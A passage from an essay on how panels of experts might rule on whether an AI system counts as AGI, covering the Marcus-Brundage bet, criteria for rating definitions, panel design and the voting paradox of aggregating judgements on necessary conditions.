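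At those stakes, Brundage would need to be about 91 per cent (20,000/22,000) confident to expect a gain. Early in 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17 per cent chance. The bet is still open, and Marcus cited its criteria in September 2026 in reply to Jensen Huang's claim that AGI had arrived, according to the AGI Society.

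This bet is a much better milestone than "most experts agree", because someone who disputes the outcome has to say which task they mean. But the outcome still depends partly on opinion. A panel of judges that both men accept will decide the bet with "broad discretion", and somebody has to say whether a screenplay is good enough for an Oscar. Brundage needs eight successes to win, and only six tasks fall outside the most difficult group, so at least two must come from that group. Some readers objected that this puts the bar far above ordinary human intelligence. Their objection seems right if the bet is meant to define AGI. It matters less if eight successes are only meant to be strong evidence of AGI, because a system could then be an AGI without achieving them.

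Another reader of Marcus and Brundage noticed that most of the tasks have no stated success rate. If only 30 per cent of a model's legal briefs are free of invented cases, ten attempts will produce at least one clean brief 97 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰). The mathematical task has had the opposite problem since the two men clarified it, because success now requires 20 correct translations out of 20. A system that gets each translation right 95 per cent of the time would pass only 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰). The judges can use their discretion to correct for this, but they would have less to argue about if each task had a stated success rate.

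### A procedure for a panel

If a government or two companies still want experts to rule on whether a system is an AGI, they need a definition and a named system before appointing anyone. In June 2026, Aguilera Briones published a framework for comparing definitions. He rates each one low, partial or high on five points: whether it supplies a test that competent people could apply and get the same answer, requires breadth that nobody can narrow after seeing the results, says what part autonomy plays, states a precise standard of comparison, and will mean the same thing in later years. He refuses to add up the ratings, because a total would hide where a definition is weak.

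The charter's definition, which the 2019 contract closely follows, is rated "partial" on all five points. The ten-ability definition is rated "high" on three and "partial" on autonomy and stability over time. A panel's sponsors could improve the ten-ability definition by stating whether answers to a user's prompts are enough and by setting the tests and their weights before testing begins. The five points are a useful checklist even if others would rate the definitions differently.

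The name "Astra" isn't specific enough either, because the system's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on the harness. The panel should rule on one version of a model with stated software, tools and spending limits.

The sponsors should then choose members for the questions they can answer, so the panel needs test designers and machine-learning researchers as well as philosophers. Turing, by contrast, said in 1952 that the jury for his test should not be experts on machines. That makes sense if the jury is judging whether a machine can pass as human, but not if it has to notice that the test questions had leaked.

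Nobody with money at stake should vote. Companies often settle disputes by each naming one arbitrator and letting those two pick a third, but if the first two vote as their sponsors hope, the third decides alone. It would be better for an outside body to choose the whole panel. Aguilera Briones suggests recording financial, professional and intellectual interests separately, so that people don't treat a disagreement about doctrine as a conflict of interest. Tim Maudlin's old argument against computational accounts of consciousness is a reason to expect a sceptical vote from him, but it isn't a financial interest, as shares in a rival company would be.

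Before seeing any results, each member should write down what would change their mind. This identifies people like the immovable sceptic, whose refusal is uninformative, and those who would accept almost anything. Someone who can't name any result that would matter could still help write the definition, but there is little point asking them whether a system meets it. The written statements also make it harder for members to claim, after seeing the scores, that they had always wanted a different test.

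Members should vote privately before they discuss the case, because opinions formed together are much weaker evidence than independent ones. After the discussion they can vote again. The second vote may well be more accurate, since somebody may have spotted a mistake in the evidence, but only the first shows how many people reached the conclusion on their own. The panel should publish both votes, along with each member's verdict on each condition and the reasons of anyone who dissents. Microsoft and OpenAI announced only that a panel would verify AGI. If the panel had reported only "verified", the public would not have known whether the vote was 5 to 0 or 3 to 2.

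Finally, the panel needs a review date, because models improve and the meanings of words change. A panel in 2030 might accept a system that an earlier panel would have rejected, just because people had got used to calling such systems intelligent. The new panel could check for this by judging an old system alongside the new one. If it accepts a model that the first panel rejected on the same evidence, the standard has changed. When a panel changes its definition on purpose, the change should apply only to later cases.

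Nobody seems to have tried the whole procedure. A simple trial would be to give two separate panels the same definition and evidence and see whether they agree.

### When the votes conflict

Even a careful panel can contradict itself. Suppose its definition has two necessary conditions, broad ability and lasting learning, and three members vote as follows:

| Member | Broad ability? | Lasting learning? | So is it an AGI? |
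|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 2 to 1 |

Each condition has a 2 to 1 majority, and the members have agreed that a system meeting both is an AGI. Yet only Ana thinks this system is one. None of the three has made an error of logic. The panel will accept the system as an AGI if it votes on the conditions and draws the conclusion from the results, but will reject it if it votes directly on the conclusion.

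Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) that no voting rule eliminates this problem. If a rule must work for any consistent set of individual opinions, give every member the same influence, and settle each statement in the same way using only the votes on that statement, it cannot always produce a complete and consistent set of group judgements. A panel therefore has to give something up. If it votes on the conditions, it ignores what its members think about the conclusion, and if it votes on the conclusion, it may be unable to say which condition the system failed.

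The choice affects which mistakes the panel makes. Suppose each of the three members is right about each condition 80 per cent of the time, independently. The chance that the panel calls the system an AGI is then:

| The truth | Voting on the conditions | Voting on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The system meets both conditions | 80% | 70% |
| It meets only one | 9% | 7% |
| It meets neither | 1% | 0.5% |

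Voting on the conditions misses fewer real AGIs but also accepts a few more systems that don't qualify. It also suits a panel of specialists better, because the members who know about learning can settle that question without having to judge everything else. Its main weakness is that members can manipulate it. If Ben wants his "no" to prevail, he can pretend to doubt the system's breadth as well. The breadth condition then fails by 2 votes to 1, so the panel rejects the claim that the system is an AGI. Signed reasons make this harder, because Ben would have to defend a view he doesn't hold.

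The sponsors should choose the voting method before the members vote. Otherwise, in a case like this one, the company that wants the answer to be "yes" will argue for voting on conditions, and the other will argue for voting on conclusions.

### When recognition comes late

Experts can take a long time to accept something true. Alfred Wegener argued in 1912 that the continents move, and most geologists agreed only in the 1960s. Under a contract like Microsoft's, even a one-year delay in accepting AGI could have been worth billions. If a government waited for experts to agree before applying its safety rules, the harm could happen first.

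How long a milestone lags depends partly on how many people have to agree. In a hypothetical panel of ten careful philosophers who judge independently, each has a 60 per cent chance of accepting a system that is an AGI and a 10 per cent chance of accepting one that isn't.

| Acceptances needed | Chance of reaching that number if it is an AGI | Chance if it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 99% | 7% |
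| 6 of 10 | 63% | 0.015% |
| 8 of 10 | 17% | less than 0.0001% |

A simple majority would miss a real AGI more than a third of the time. It would hardly ever accept a false one, which suits a contract that ends payments permanently. Someone who wants an early warning should prefer a threshold of three acceptances out of ten and tolerate some false alarms. Aguilera Briones makes the same distinction between definitions, since mistakes that are reasonable in one meant to trigger protection early would be unacceptable in one used to settle a dispute. A real panel would do much worse than these figures because its members read the same articles and share some blind spots. If all ten overlook the same leak in a test, requiring more votes won't reveal it.

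A government may not need a verdict on AGI to protect people. If it is worried that AI agents will break into hospital computers, it can test models for that ability and apply its rules to those that have it.
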